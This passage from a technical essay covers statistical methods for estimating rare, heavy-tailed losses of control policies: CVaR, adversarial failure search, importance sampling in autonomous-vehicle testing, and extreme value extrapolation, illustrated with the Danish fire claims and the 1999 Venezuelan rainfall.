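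The quantile is the better choice if the policies have tails of the same shape. Suppose both have Pareto losses with α = 1.5, but one policy's losses are 30% larger. Its quantiles and CVaRs are then all 30% higher, so the two measures agree on which policy is worse. With 1,000 runs of each policy, the estimated 99% quantiles put them in the right order about 80% of the time, and the estimated CVaRs about 70%. The tails may have the same shape when an evaluator compares two versions of a well-understood policy. But an evaluator who fears that a new policy has traded frequent small losses for a rare large one can't assume this, because that trade changes the shape of the tail.

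However, an estimate of CVaR can be badly wrong without looking imprecise. When a test of the risky policy contains no disaster, the estimated CVaR has a standard error of zero, just as the average does. An evaluator can also compute an upper bound on a quantile for any distribution of losses, but needs to know the largest possible loss to compute one for CVaR.

Suppose the evaluator knows that no run of the risky policy can lose more than 2,000. With fewer than 299 clean runs, the evaluator can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a disaster exceeds 1%, so the upper bound on the 99% CVaR is the maximum loss of 2,000. The bound falls to about 600 after 1,000 clean runs and to about 199, the true value, after 3,000. After 12,000 clean runs it would be about 49. If the maximum loss were ten times as large, the evaluator would need about ten times as many clean runs to reach the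 same bounds.

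## The case for searching for failures

When a test of the risky policy happens to contain no disaster, the mean, the quantiles and the CVaR are all computed from harmless runs, so none of them reflects the danger. Some researchers therefore put less effort into summarizing ordinary runs and more into provoking failures. Others concentrate on limiting the damage a failure can do.

### Taleb's argument for limiting exposure

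Taleb argues that data can show that a tail is heavy but never that it is thin. One enormous loss rules out a normal distribution, while a long series of small losses is compatible with either kind of tail. His example is the Argentine stock market, whose one-day fall on 12 August 2019 revealed a much heavier tail than earlier prices had suggested.

The tail affects how large a new record loss is, but not how often one occurs. After 1,000 runs of the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, a loss that breaks the record is on average three times the old record. For the wider normal distribution from the earlier comparison, it is on average less than 10% above the old record.

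Taleb therefore recommends changing the exposure instead of trying to forecast the shock. Suppose a protective device caps every loss at 100, whatever the value of α. If α is 1.5, the device lowers the mean loss only from 3 to 2.8, but if α is 1.1, it lowers the mean from 11 to 4.7. An evaluator who cannot tell these two tails apart could be wrong about the mean by a factor of almost four without the device, but by a factor of less than two with it.

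He also suggests checking whether harm grows faster than the shock that causes it, which requires no probabilities. In one of his examples, a trader earns 1 − x² per day, where x is the size of the market's move. Over a week with five moves of 1 and two days without any move, the trader gains 2. In a week with a single move of 5, the average move is the same, but the trader loses 18. Someone evaluating a grid policy could similarly disconnect one line, then two, then four, and see whether the loss more than doubles each time.

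But protection usually costs something. If the device costs 0.5 per run, it is worth buying when α is 1.1, because it saves 6.3 on average, but not when α is 1.5, because it saves only 0.2. The evaluator therefore still needs some idea of the tail to decide. If the device fails in one of every 100 events it should stop, whatever their size, it still removes 99% of the mean loss beyond 100, but the tail index is the same as without the device. If it fails more often in the largest events, it removes less of that loss.

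### The 100/q rule

To decide whether a policy needs protection, an evaluator would like to know q, the probability that a run ends in failure. The simplest method is to run the policy N times and count the failures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of this estimate, which is its variance divided by q², as

(1 − q) / (qN).

Estimating a small failure probability q with a standard error of 10% of q takes about 100/q runs, the same as for the risky policy's disasters. The evaluator has to wait for about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if the policy fails once in a million.

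Even very large fleets fall short of this for the worst accidents. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with passengers and no human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would include two or three fatal crashes, and reaching 100 would take 7 to 9 billion miles. The miles also don't all come from one policy, since crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 list three versions of Waymo's software.

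### Adversarial search

In a simulator, the evaluator can choose each run's starting conditions and so can search for those that make the policy fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) introduced an early method of this kind for learned policies and tested it on a simulated car and humanoid. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had.

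The difficulty is that a good policy fails too rarely for anyone to learn from its failures. Uesato and colleagues instead used weaker versions of the same policy, which fail often. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the starting conditions of runs by the weaker versions, and whether each run failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
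3. Draw many possible starting conditions for the final policy, and run it only on those that the network rates as most dangerous.

The third step saves effort because a prediction takes much less computation than a run. The search found failures 198 times as fast as random testing on one task and 3,100 times as fast on the other. For a policy that fails once in 100,000 runs, speed-ups of that size would reduce the average number of runs needed to find a first failure from 100,000 to about 500 and about 30, respectively.

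The method assumes that the final policy fails in situations similar to those where its weaker versions failed. A simpler search, which only replays the starting conditions of earlier failures, depends on this assumption even more. If the final policy handles all of those conditions, the replay search will never find the failures that remain.

More recent searches also alter the objects a policy has to handle. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of ordinary objects until a robot can no longer grasp, insert or open them. These changes exposed catastrophic failures that standard tests had missed, but the search does not measure how often a robot will encounter such shapes in use. Engineers call this kind of search falsification, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes it from estimating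 the probability of failure.

### Importance weights

An evaluator can get a probability from deliberately dangerous tests by correcting for how much more often they include dangerous scenarios. Each run receives an importance weight, which *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) defines as

w(x) = (natural probability of scenario x) / (probability of x in the test).

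The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose two power lines fail together on 0.1% of days, and a switching policy then causes a blackout half the time but works on all other days. The probability of a blackout is 0.05%, so by the 100/q rule, plain sampling would need about 200,000 runs. The evaluator instead includes a double fault in half of the test runs. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In a test of 300 runs, about 150 have a double fault and about 75 of those end in a blackout, so the estimate is 75 × 0.002/300 = 0.05%. Its standard error is 10% of the true value, the same as with 200,000 ordinary runs.

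Weights can remove the infinite variance of a heavy-tailed loss if the simulator can produce large losses on demand. Suppose the loss is Pareto with α = 1.5, and the evaluator draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.75 instead. A loss of x then has the weight 2x^(−0.75), so the weighted loss is 2x^0.25. This has the same mean as the original loss, 3, and a finite variance, also 3. The average of 1,000 weighted losses has a standard error of 0.055, while the plain average of 1,000 runs is typically wrong by about 0.3.

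This precise estimate is accurate only if the simulator has the right tail. If the real α is 1.3, the true mean is 4.3, but the evaluator will still get an estimate very close to 3.

### Failures that the test distribution neglects

The estimate is unbiased as long as every scenario that can lead to failure has some chance of appearing in the test. But if that chance is small, the test may still miss the scenario. Suppose the switching policy also causes a blackout on one ordinary day in 2,000 because of a software fault that nobody suspects. This doubles the true probability of a blackout to 0.1%.

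About 150 of the 300 test runs are ordinary days, and 93% of such tests will not include the second kind of blackout. The evaluator will report about 0.05%, with a misleadingly small standard error. In most of the remaining tests, one ordinary day ends in a blackout. Its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, which is 1,000 times that of a double fault, so the estimate jumps to about 0.7%. Most tests give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is far too high, as with the average of a heavy-tailed loss.

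*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance weights to harmful outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the test produces more failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) likewise finds that estimates become less stable when a system can fail in several separate ways.

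This helps to explain why Uesato and colleagues gained much less when they estimated failure rates. They sampled starting conditions more often if the network rated them as dangerous, and then reweighted the results. On the two tasks, the estimates needed 14 and 34 times fewer runs than plain sampling, compared with 198 and 3,100 times fewer for the search. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to include every common kind of failure in the right proportion. When their network missed a region of failures, the estimated rate was too low.

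Another method, splitting, works without anyone deciding in advance which scenarios are dangerous. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* breaks a rare failure into a sequence of less rare steps. The evaluator runs the simulation until some runs reach an early warning level, such as one overloaded line, then restarts many copies from those points and counts how many reach the next level. If failure is the sixth level and one run in ten reaches each level from the one before, the failure probability is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 32,000 partial runs would estimate it to within 10%, compared with 100 million full runs without splitting. Splitting helps little if the policy goes from normal operation to disaster without passing through any warning level.

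### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

The best-known use of importance weights for testing a policy comes from research on automated driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built a traffic simulator from recordings of human drivers. Ten times a second, the simulator picks one of 33 actions, such as changing lanes or braking, for each vehicle around the automated one, with probabilities estimated from the recordings. When a crash is possible, a neural network can make the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous.

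The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step, the natural probability of the action taken divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a driver naturally cuts in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. A run with one cut-in then has a weight of about 0.001, and a run with two has a weight of about 0.000001.

In a simulated test on 400 metres of two-lane highway, the automated car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and once in 312 in the altered traffic. To get a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% on either side of the estimate, Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but the test was only about 2,100 times as fast because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would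 have been enough.

They checked the result against 234 million runs in natural traffic and found the same crash rate within the precision of the test. But those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily have missed an error of 20%. They also tried a simpler way of training the network. With this method, crashes in the test became much more common as training went on, but the estimated crash rate was too low. An evaluator who judged the test by its number of crashes would have chosen the wrong version.

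Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each in natural traffic. With so few runs, the estimate depends heavily on whether the network found every important way to crash. If one kind of crash happened in 1% of the altered runs, it would not appear in about three in ten tests of 117 runs, and its weight in the estimate could be large.

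### The 2026 assessment of Autoware

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed safety test for regulators and other outside evaluators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They simulated about 3,500 laps of a test track with roundabouts, traffic lights and other vehicles, and estimated a crash rate of one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

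At a rate that high, importance weights are hardly necessary, since plain sampling would give an estimate to within 10% after about 33,000 simulated miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, plain sampling would need about 33 million. The test was more useful for the failures it found. In one small roundabout, the car replanned its path to avoid an entering vehicle and then stayed stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In other runs, the car hit vehicles that had failed to give way, or stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted another driver's movements without accounting for that driver's red light.

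The developers could act on these findings without knowing how often each fault would occur on real roads, but the crash rate depends on how often the simulated drivers make mistakes. The method paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated drivers who sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled real accident statistics. They assumed that a small change in an error's probability changes the crash rate in proportion. Human drivers in the finished simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. Because the researchers had tuned the simulation to real crashes, this match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be.

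Error probabilities that reproduce the crash rate of human drivers can also still be wrong for an automated car. Two sets of probabilities could produce the same number of crashes between humans but very different numbers for a car that reacts badly to one particular error. In the switching example, if double faults happen on 0.2% of days instead of 0.1%, their weights and the estimate should both be twice as large, but an evaluator couldn't tell this from the 300 test runs. An evaluator who is unsure of the frequency can still report that the policy fails in half of all double faults, and let the grid's operator supply the rate of double faults there.

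### Failures outside the simulator

The simulated tests of Autoware left out the part of the system that interprets camera and sensor data. The software received the exact positions of all other vehicles, so the tests could not reveal crashes caused by perception errors, such as failing to distinguish a lorry from the sky. Liu and colleagues name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the most significant challenges for their method. The earlier tests by Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. A failure that happens only in fog has zero probability in such a test, so weighting the results cannot correct for its absence.

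Testers can also choose dangerous scenarios based on the wrong driver. Liu and colleagues decide which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how likely each would be to cause a crash if a human were driving the tested car. Situations that are easy for people but hard for the software therefore get no extra tests. These situations may matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their test still exposed the roundabout fault, because it consists of whole laps in realistic traffic and so includes many ordinary situations.

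For these reasons, a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a real track, using a robotic dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten cases. If the ten cases had been a random sample of such situations, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers chose the cases to cover different levels of risk, so this calculation does not strictly apply, and they present the tests only as a demonstration.

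An evaluator can test the search by planting faults in a copy of the policy and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, it is probably good at finding faults of that kind, but the evaluator can plant only faults that someone has thought of. Repeated searching makes this limitation more serious, because the developer repairs only the faults that the search finds. In the switching example, once a developer had fixed the response to double faults, the policy would pass every later double-fault test but still cause half as many blackouts as before.

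## Estimating a quantile beyond the largest observed loss

A deliberate search needs a simulator or a test track. An evaluator who has only the records of ordinary runs can still try to estimate losses larger than any on record, by assuming that the tail behaves much the same beyond the data as within them. Engineers have long had to do this. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the example of a sea wall that must last 100 years where there are only ten years of sea-level records. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems, rests on a theorem about the shape of tails.

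### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

Choose a high threshold u and keep only the runs whose loss L is above it. These losses are the exceedances, and L − u is the excess. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published the theorem in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975. For a very wide class of loss distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

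P(L − u > y, given that L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for y above 0.

The scale σ depends on the threshold, but the shape ξ does not. The approximation becomes exact in the limit, for all y (measured in units of σ) at once, as u approaches the largest possible loss, or infinity if there is none. The sign of ξ determines the kind of tail:

- If ξ is above 0, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. As Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, note, the average of the kth power of the loss does not exist when k is 1/ξ or more. The variance is therefore infinite from ξ = 1/2 upwards and the mean from ξ = 1.
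- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. Normal and lognormal losses belong here.
- If ξ is below 0, losses have a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ|.

*Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) gives an early version of the result, described in terms of how much longer a light bulb will last after burning for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, the remaining life has the same distribution however old the bulb is. De Haan proved that, for lifetimes without an upper limit, the remaining life of a very old bulb can have only two limiting shapes after rescaling, the exponential and the Pareto type. The Pareto type arises exactly when the tail is a power law apart from a slowly changing factor.

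Few limiting shapes are possible because the shape must stay the same, apart from its scale, when the threshold rises. If excesses over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, excesses over any higher threshold v follow a GPD with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, excesses over every threshold u follow a GPD exactly, with ξ = 2/3 and σ = 2u/3.

The theorem has a condition that, according to *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975), holds for all common continuous distributions. It can fail when, even far out in the tail, single values hold a substantial share of the remaining probability. The example Pareto loss fails the condition once a contract caps losses at 1,000, because nearly every loss above 999 is then exactly 1,000. The risky policy also fails it, because it has only two possible outcomes.

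The theorem also does not specify how high the threshold must be, and convergence can be very slow. For normal losses, ξ should be 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, fitted a GPD to 10 million normal observations above the 99% quantile and estimated ξ as −0.088. For the lognormal, where ξ should also be 0, the best-fitting value above the 80% quantile was 0.28.

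A fit of this kind can still be useful over a limited range. When Belzile and Davison extended the lognormal fit from the 80% quantile to the 99.9% quantile, the estimate was only 3% too high. With ξ set to its theoretically correct value of 0, the estimate was about half the true value. The fitted ξ describes the tail near the data, and the tail much further out may differ.

### Peaks over threshold

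The standard way of applying the theorem is called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Collect the k losses above it and subtract u from each.
3. Find the ξ and σ that make these excesses most probable. This is called maximum likelihood.
4. Check the fit, for instance by plotting the recorded excesses against the corresponding quantiles of the fitted curve. The points should lie close to a straight line.
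5. Calculate the quantile and the CVaR from the fitted curve.

The formulas for the last step appear side by side in the lecture slides *Extreme Value Theory* by Dodson. With n runs, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about k/n. Let s = k/(n(1 − p)), which measures how many times rarer the target is than the threshold. Then

q_p = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1), and

CVaR_p = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ/(1 − ξ) − 1), provided ξ is below 1.

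The first formula comes from setting k/n times the GPD probability equal to 1 − p and solving for the loss. The second averages the quantiles beyond that level. At ξ = 1 or above, the mean excess is infinite and so is the CVaR. (When ξ is 0, the formulas become u + σ ln s and u + σ(1 + ln s).)

If 50 of 1,000 runs of the example loss exceed the threshold, the threshold is near the 95% quantile, 7.37, and σ is 4.91. A loss level exceeded once in 100,000 runs is exceeded 5,000 times less often than the threshold, so s is 5,000. With the true ξ of 2/3, the formulas give the correct quantile of 2,154 and the correct CVaR of 6,463.

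However, an evaluator has to estimate ξ, and 50 exceedances are too few to do so precisely. The large-sample standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.24 here. About 8% of such tests would therefore give an estimate of 1 or more, which implies an infinite CVaR, even though the policy's true CVaR is finite. Belzile and Davison also found that maximum likelihood performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more. They add that such tails are rare in applications, but several of the insurance losses described earlier have them.

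Other ways of fitting the curve can rule out the right answer. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, who train policies on tail estimates of this kind, calculate ξ from the mean m and the variance V of the excesses:

ξ = (1 − m²/V)/2.

This estimate of ξ is always below 1/2, so the method can never recover the example loss's true value of 2/3. Pérez Mendoza and Godin acknowledge that their method requires ξ below 1/2, so an evaluator who suspects infinite variance needs a different method.

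### Hill's estimator and Weissman's formula

Someone who is confident that the tail is a power law can use a simpler and more precise method. If L follows a Pareto distribution above u, then ln(L/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. Bruce Hill's estimator, from 1975, is therefore an average of logarithms:

ξ̂ = (1/k) × the sum of ln(L/u) over the k losses above u.

The threshold is usually one of the recorded losses, in this example the 51st largest. Because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, the standard error of ξ̂ is ξ/√k. Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2019), in *The coupling method in extreme value theory*, show that this formula also holds approximately when the tail is only close to a Pareto, as long as the resulting bias is small compared with the noise. For 50 exceedances, the standard error is 0.094, well under half that of the GPD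 fit.

Ishay Weissman's formula of 1978 then extends the tail from the threshold to the target:

q̂_p = u × s^ξ̂.

This is the GPD quantile formula with σ set to ξu, as it is for an exact Pareto. Hill's method gains its precision by assuming this relation instead of estimating σ from the data.

### From 1,000 runs to one in 100,000

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs of the example loss and wants to estimate the loss that the policy exceeds once in 100,000 runs. The largest loss in such a test is typically about 130, but the true value is 2,154. The evaluator would need about 300,000 runs to put an upper bound on this value without assuming anything about the tail.

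The estimate of ξ will fall within 1.96 standard errors of 2/3 in about 95% of tests, which means between 0.48 and 0.85. At the lower end, Weissman's formula gives

7.37 × 5,000^0.482 ≈ 450,

and at the upper end it gives

7.37 × 5,000^0.852 ≈ 10,400.

The quantile estimates differ by a factor of 23, although the estimates of ξ differ by less than a factor of two. This is because ξ is an exponent, and the formula multiplies the loss by 10^ξ̂ each time the target becomes ten times rarer. The correct multiple is 4.6, but the low estimate of ξ gives 3.0 and the high one gives 7.1. The error compounds over the 3.7 factors of ten between the threshold and the target.

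| Loss exceeded once in | True value | 95% range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | 100 | 49 to 206 |
| 10,000 runs | 464 | 147 to 1,460 |
| 100,000 runs | 2,154 | 450 to 10,400 |
| 1 million runs | 10,000 | 1,350 to 74,000 |

These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the threshold itself, which hardly matters for distant targets. In the fitted formula, the standard error of ln q̂_p is approximately

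ξ × ln(s)/√k.

Bobbia and colleagues conclude that the estimate is reliable only if ln(s) is small compared with √k, which limits how far one can extrapolate. Here ln(s) is 8.5 and √k is 7.1, so the condition is not met.

The CVaR is even less certain because its formula also divides by 1 − ξ̂. The same range of ξ gives a CVaR from about 860 to 70,000. A full GPD fit, which does not assume the relation between σ and u, would widen the range for the quantile to roughly 100 to 40,000. This estimate uses large-sample formulas, which are rough with only 50 exceedances.

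An evaluator's confidence interval can also mislead. The usual interval uses the estimated ξ in the standard error, so a low estimate comes with a narrow interval, as with the sample average. A test that gives 450 would have an upper limit of only about 1,400, below the true value. In simulations, *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) found that a conventional interval for ξ had very poor coverage when there were few exceedances. The paper favors an interval that includes every ξ for which the observed estimate would not be surprising. For the test that gives 450, that interval would just reach the true value.

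Extrapolation is still of some use. Half of all such tests would give an estimate between about 1,250 and 3,700, whereas the wider normal distribution from the earlier comparison, which has the same mean and 99% quantile, would put the loss at only 37. An operator can learn a lot from these 1,000 runs about whether a loss above 300 is plausible, but little about whether to hold reserves of 1,000 or 5,000.

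If the tail is Pareto, more data make the estimate more precise. An evaluator who always uses the top 5% of losses needs about 5,200 runs to get within a factor of two of the true value at 95% confidence, and about 75,000 to get within 20%. Reaching that precision without extrapolating takes about 5 million runs.

### Choosing the threshold

All these calculations assume an exactly Pareto tail, so any threshold would work. For most real losses, a low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary runs that do not follow the tail's pattern, while a high threshold makes the estimate noisy because it leaves few exceedances.

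A small change to the example shows both problems. Suppose each run also has a fixed loss of 10, added to the Pareto loss. The true one-in-100,000 loss is then 2,164, and the tail index is still 1.5. But Hill's estimator depends on ratios of losses, and the fixed loss brings those ratios closer to 1. The table gives typical results from 1,000 runs, with the interval the evaluator would usually report.

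| Exceedances used | Typical estimate of ξ (true value 0.67) | Typical estimate of the loss | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 146 | 104 to 205 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 457 | 185 to 1,130 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1,190 | 126 to 11,400 |

The estimate from 200 exceedances looks the most precise but is the furthest from the true value. Only the interval from ten exceedances contains the true value, and its upper end is 90 times its lower end. An evaluator who used 50 exceedances would also conclude that α is about 2.6 and that the variance is finite.

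A GPD fit would avoid this error, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the excesses unchanged. Other departures from the limiting shape can still bias it. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proposes intervals that allow for bias in Hill's estimator, but the evaluator must specify how large the departure from a Pareto might be. The paper offers a rule of thumb based on the Student-t distribution. Belzile and Davison consider such departures extremely difficult to estimate from data.

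Many evaluators choose the threshold by eye. They estimate ξ at a series of thresholds, plot the results, and look for the point above which the estimates stop changing. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they can look stable even when they are wrong.

Automated methods remove the need for judgement at each step. A common method fits a GPD at every threshold on a list, tests each fit, and picks a threshold above which the fits pass. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use such a method because the losses change throughout training and need a new threshold each time. If no threshold passes, they use the ordinary average of the worst losses. Running many tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Belzile and Davison point out that the usual correction assumes independent tests, but tests on overlapping data are not independent. The resulting error seems to be small in simulations.

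Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for selecting a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. In one set of simulations, with 2,000 observations per sample, many automated methods for fitting a generalized Pareto distribution usually chose the lowest threshold available. No method was best for every distribution. Belzile and Davison argue that there is usually no "correct threshold", because ordinary losses turn into extreme ones gradually.

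They also applied most of the methods to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016, and estimated the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years. The methods based on GPD fits produced thresholds from 14 to 53 millimetres, but their estimates were all between 108 and 125 millimetres. The other methods, nearly all of which used Hill's estimator, produced estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres.

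The lowest of these is clearly wrong, since 45 of the recorded daily totals were above 48 millimetres. The highest is hard to believe, since only one total in 139 summers exceeded 118. Hill's estimator is at a disadvantage here because the rainfall tail is light, with ξ near 0.1 in most of the GPD fits. The agreement between the GPD fits is encouraging, but estimating a 100-year event from 139 years of records requires little extrapolation. A policy evaluator who extrapolates from 1,000 runs to a 1-in-100,000 event can't expect the same stability.

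Because the estimate depends so much on the threshold, it makes sense to report it at several thresholds, and an evaluator can also average over them. One method of averaging that gives more weight to thresholds that predict the largest observations well was competitive in all of Belzile and Davison's simulations. A confidence interval from a single threshold leaves out the uncertainty about which threshold to use.

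### Good fits and unseen mechanisms

A poor fit is a good reason to reject a model because, as Coles argues, a model that misrepresents the observed extremes is unlikely to work beyond them. A good fit is much weaker evidence that a model is right, since the test can only compare the curve with losses that occurred. Pérez Mendoza and Godin likewise note that failing to reject the GPD in their automated tests does not imply that the losses follow it exactly.

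The contract that caps the example loss at 1,000 illustrates this. A 1,000-run test usually never reaches the cap, and when it doesn't, every possible check of the fit gives the same result with or without the cap. But the loss exceeded once in 100,000 runs is 2,154 without the cap and 1,000 with it. An evaluator who knows about the cap can apply it to the estimate, but one who doesn't cannot discover it from such a test.

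Extrapolation is more dangerous when the tail becomes worse beyond the data. Coles notes that extrapolation assumes the process behind the losses is smooth enough to continue to unobserved levels. Large losses on an overloaded grid may meet this assumption if they come from the same chain of events as moderate ones, with more lines failing. A software fault that deletes a database does not meet it, because the ordinary losses before it include no smaller versions of that event.

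The risky policy is of this second kind. Suppose the gains in its ordinary runs are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and it still loses 2,000 once in 1,000 runs. If a 1,000-run test contains no disaster, a GPD usually fits the 50 worst runs well, often with a slightly negative ξ, which implies a ceiling on losses. The estimated loss for one run in 100,000 is then about 1, although the true value is 2,000.

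This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns thresholds close to the largest possible loss. For this policy, any threshold that high lies far above the losses from ordinary runs, where the test has no data. Choosing a threshold more carefully from the recorded losses cannot help, and neither can a wider confidence interval, which only allows for errors in fitting the ordinary runs.

If the test does include one disaster, the fit is very different. A GPD fitted to the 49 worst ordinary runs and the single loss of 2,000 has a ξ of about 0.9, close to the value of 1 at which the mean becomes infinite, and gives a one-in-100,000 loss of a few hundred. That estimate is still wrong, but a plot of the fit would show one point far from all the others. The evaluator could then find the cause of that loss and estimate the probability of the disaster separately instead of treating it as part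 of the same tail.

Coles concedes that extrapolation requires "a leap of faith". He argues that engineers and insurers have to extrapolate anyway, and that these models have no serious competitor. This is a good argument for using a GPD instead of a normal curve when losses of every size come from one process. But it doesn't show that a policy has only one way to fail. An evaluator has to establish that from knowledge of the system or by searching for failures.

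## How accurate extrapolated tail estimates have been

Extrapolated estimates are hard to check because the losses they describe seldom happen. Statisticians have tested them by refitting the same records with small changes and by comparing older estimates with later disasters. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can generate 100,000 queries, fit the tail to a few hundred, and compare the forecast with the rest.

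### Refitting the Danish fire claims

McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the Danish fire claims. He used the 2,156 claims from 1980 to 1990 that exceeded 1 million kroner in 1985 prices. The largest was 263 million kroner. Amounts in the table are in millions of kroner.

| Threshold | Claims above it | Estimate of ξ | Loss exceeded by one claim in 1,000 | Loss exceeded by one claim in 10,000 |
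|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 | 103 | 477 |
| 10, without the largest claim | 108 | 0.39 | 77 | 201 |
| 10, with an added claim of 350 | 110 | 0.60 | 118 | 469 |

The estimates at the five thresholds all lie between 38 and 46 million for the loss that one claim in 200 exceeds. About 11 recorded claims were that large, so this estimate requires no extrapolation. For the loss that one claim in 10,000 exceeds, the highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest, and the records probably contain no claim that large.

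Sampling error alone could explain this spread. At the threshold of 10 million, the standard error of ξ is 0.14, so a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.78 includes the estimates at all the other thresholds. The estimated loss also depends on the choice of curve. Bhati and colleagues' Pareto fit to the claims above 10 million had an α of 1.61, and Weissman's formula then gives a one-in-10,000 loss of about 480 million instead of 306 million.

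Removing the largest claim lowers that estimate by a third. It is also a rough test of forecasting, because it shows what an insurer might have estimated without that fire on record. The fit without the claim implies a loss above 263 million about once in 19,000 claims, or once a century at the recorded rate of claims. The fit with it implies one about every 7,400 claims, or every 38 years. If the fit without the claim were right, the chance of seeing such a loss in 11 years would be about 10%, so the forecast would have been too optimistic but not absurd.

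McNeil advises checking the largest records for errors and never dropping them as outliers. He also shows how the threshold affects prices. If an insurer covers the part of each claim between 50 and 200 million, the expected payout per claim is 0.13 million with a threshold of 10 million but 0.24 million with a threshold of 4 million. A cautious insurer might therefore prefer the lower threshold, but one competing for customers has a reason to prefer the higher one.

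In *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, Resnick argues that other statistical techniques support McNeil's conclusions. But those techniques use the same insurance claims, so their agreement doesn't show how well any of the estimates would predict losses from later fires.

### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetia airport in Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record, although earlier analyses had given no particular cause for concern. The disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people, according to *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003).

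*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares the return periods that different models give for this event. A return period is the average time between events at least that large. All the models in the table use only data from before the disaster.

| Model | Return period in years |
|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel distribution | 17,600,000 |
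| Yearly maxima, ξ estimated from the data | 4,280 |
| Yearly maxima, averaged over plausible values of ξ | 660 |
| Daily rainfall, same distribution all year | 260 |
| Daily rainfall, two seasons | 131 |

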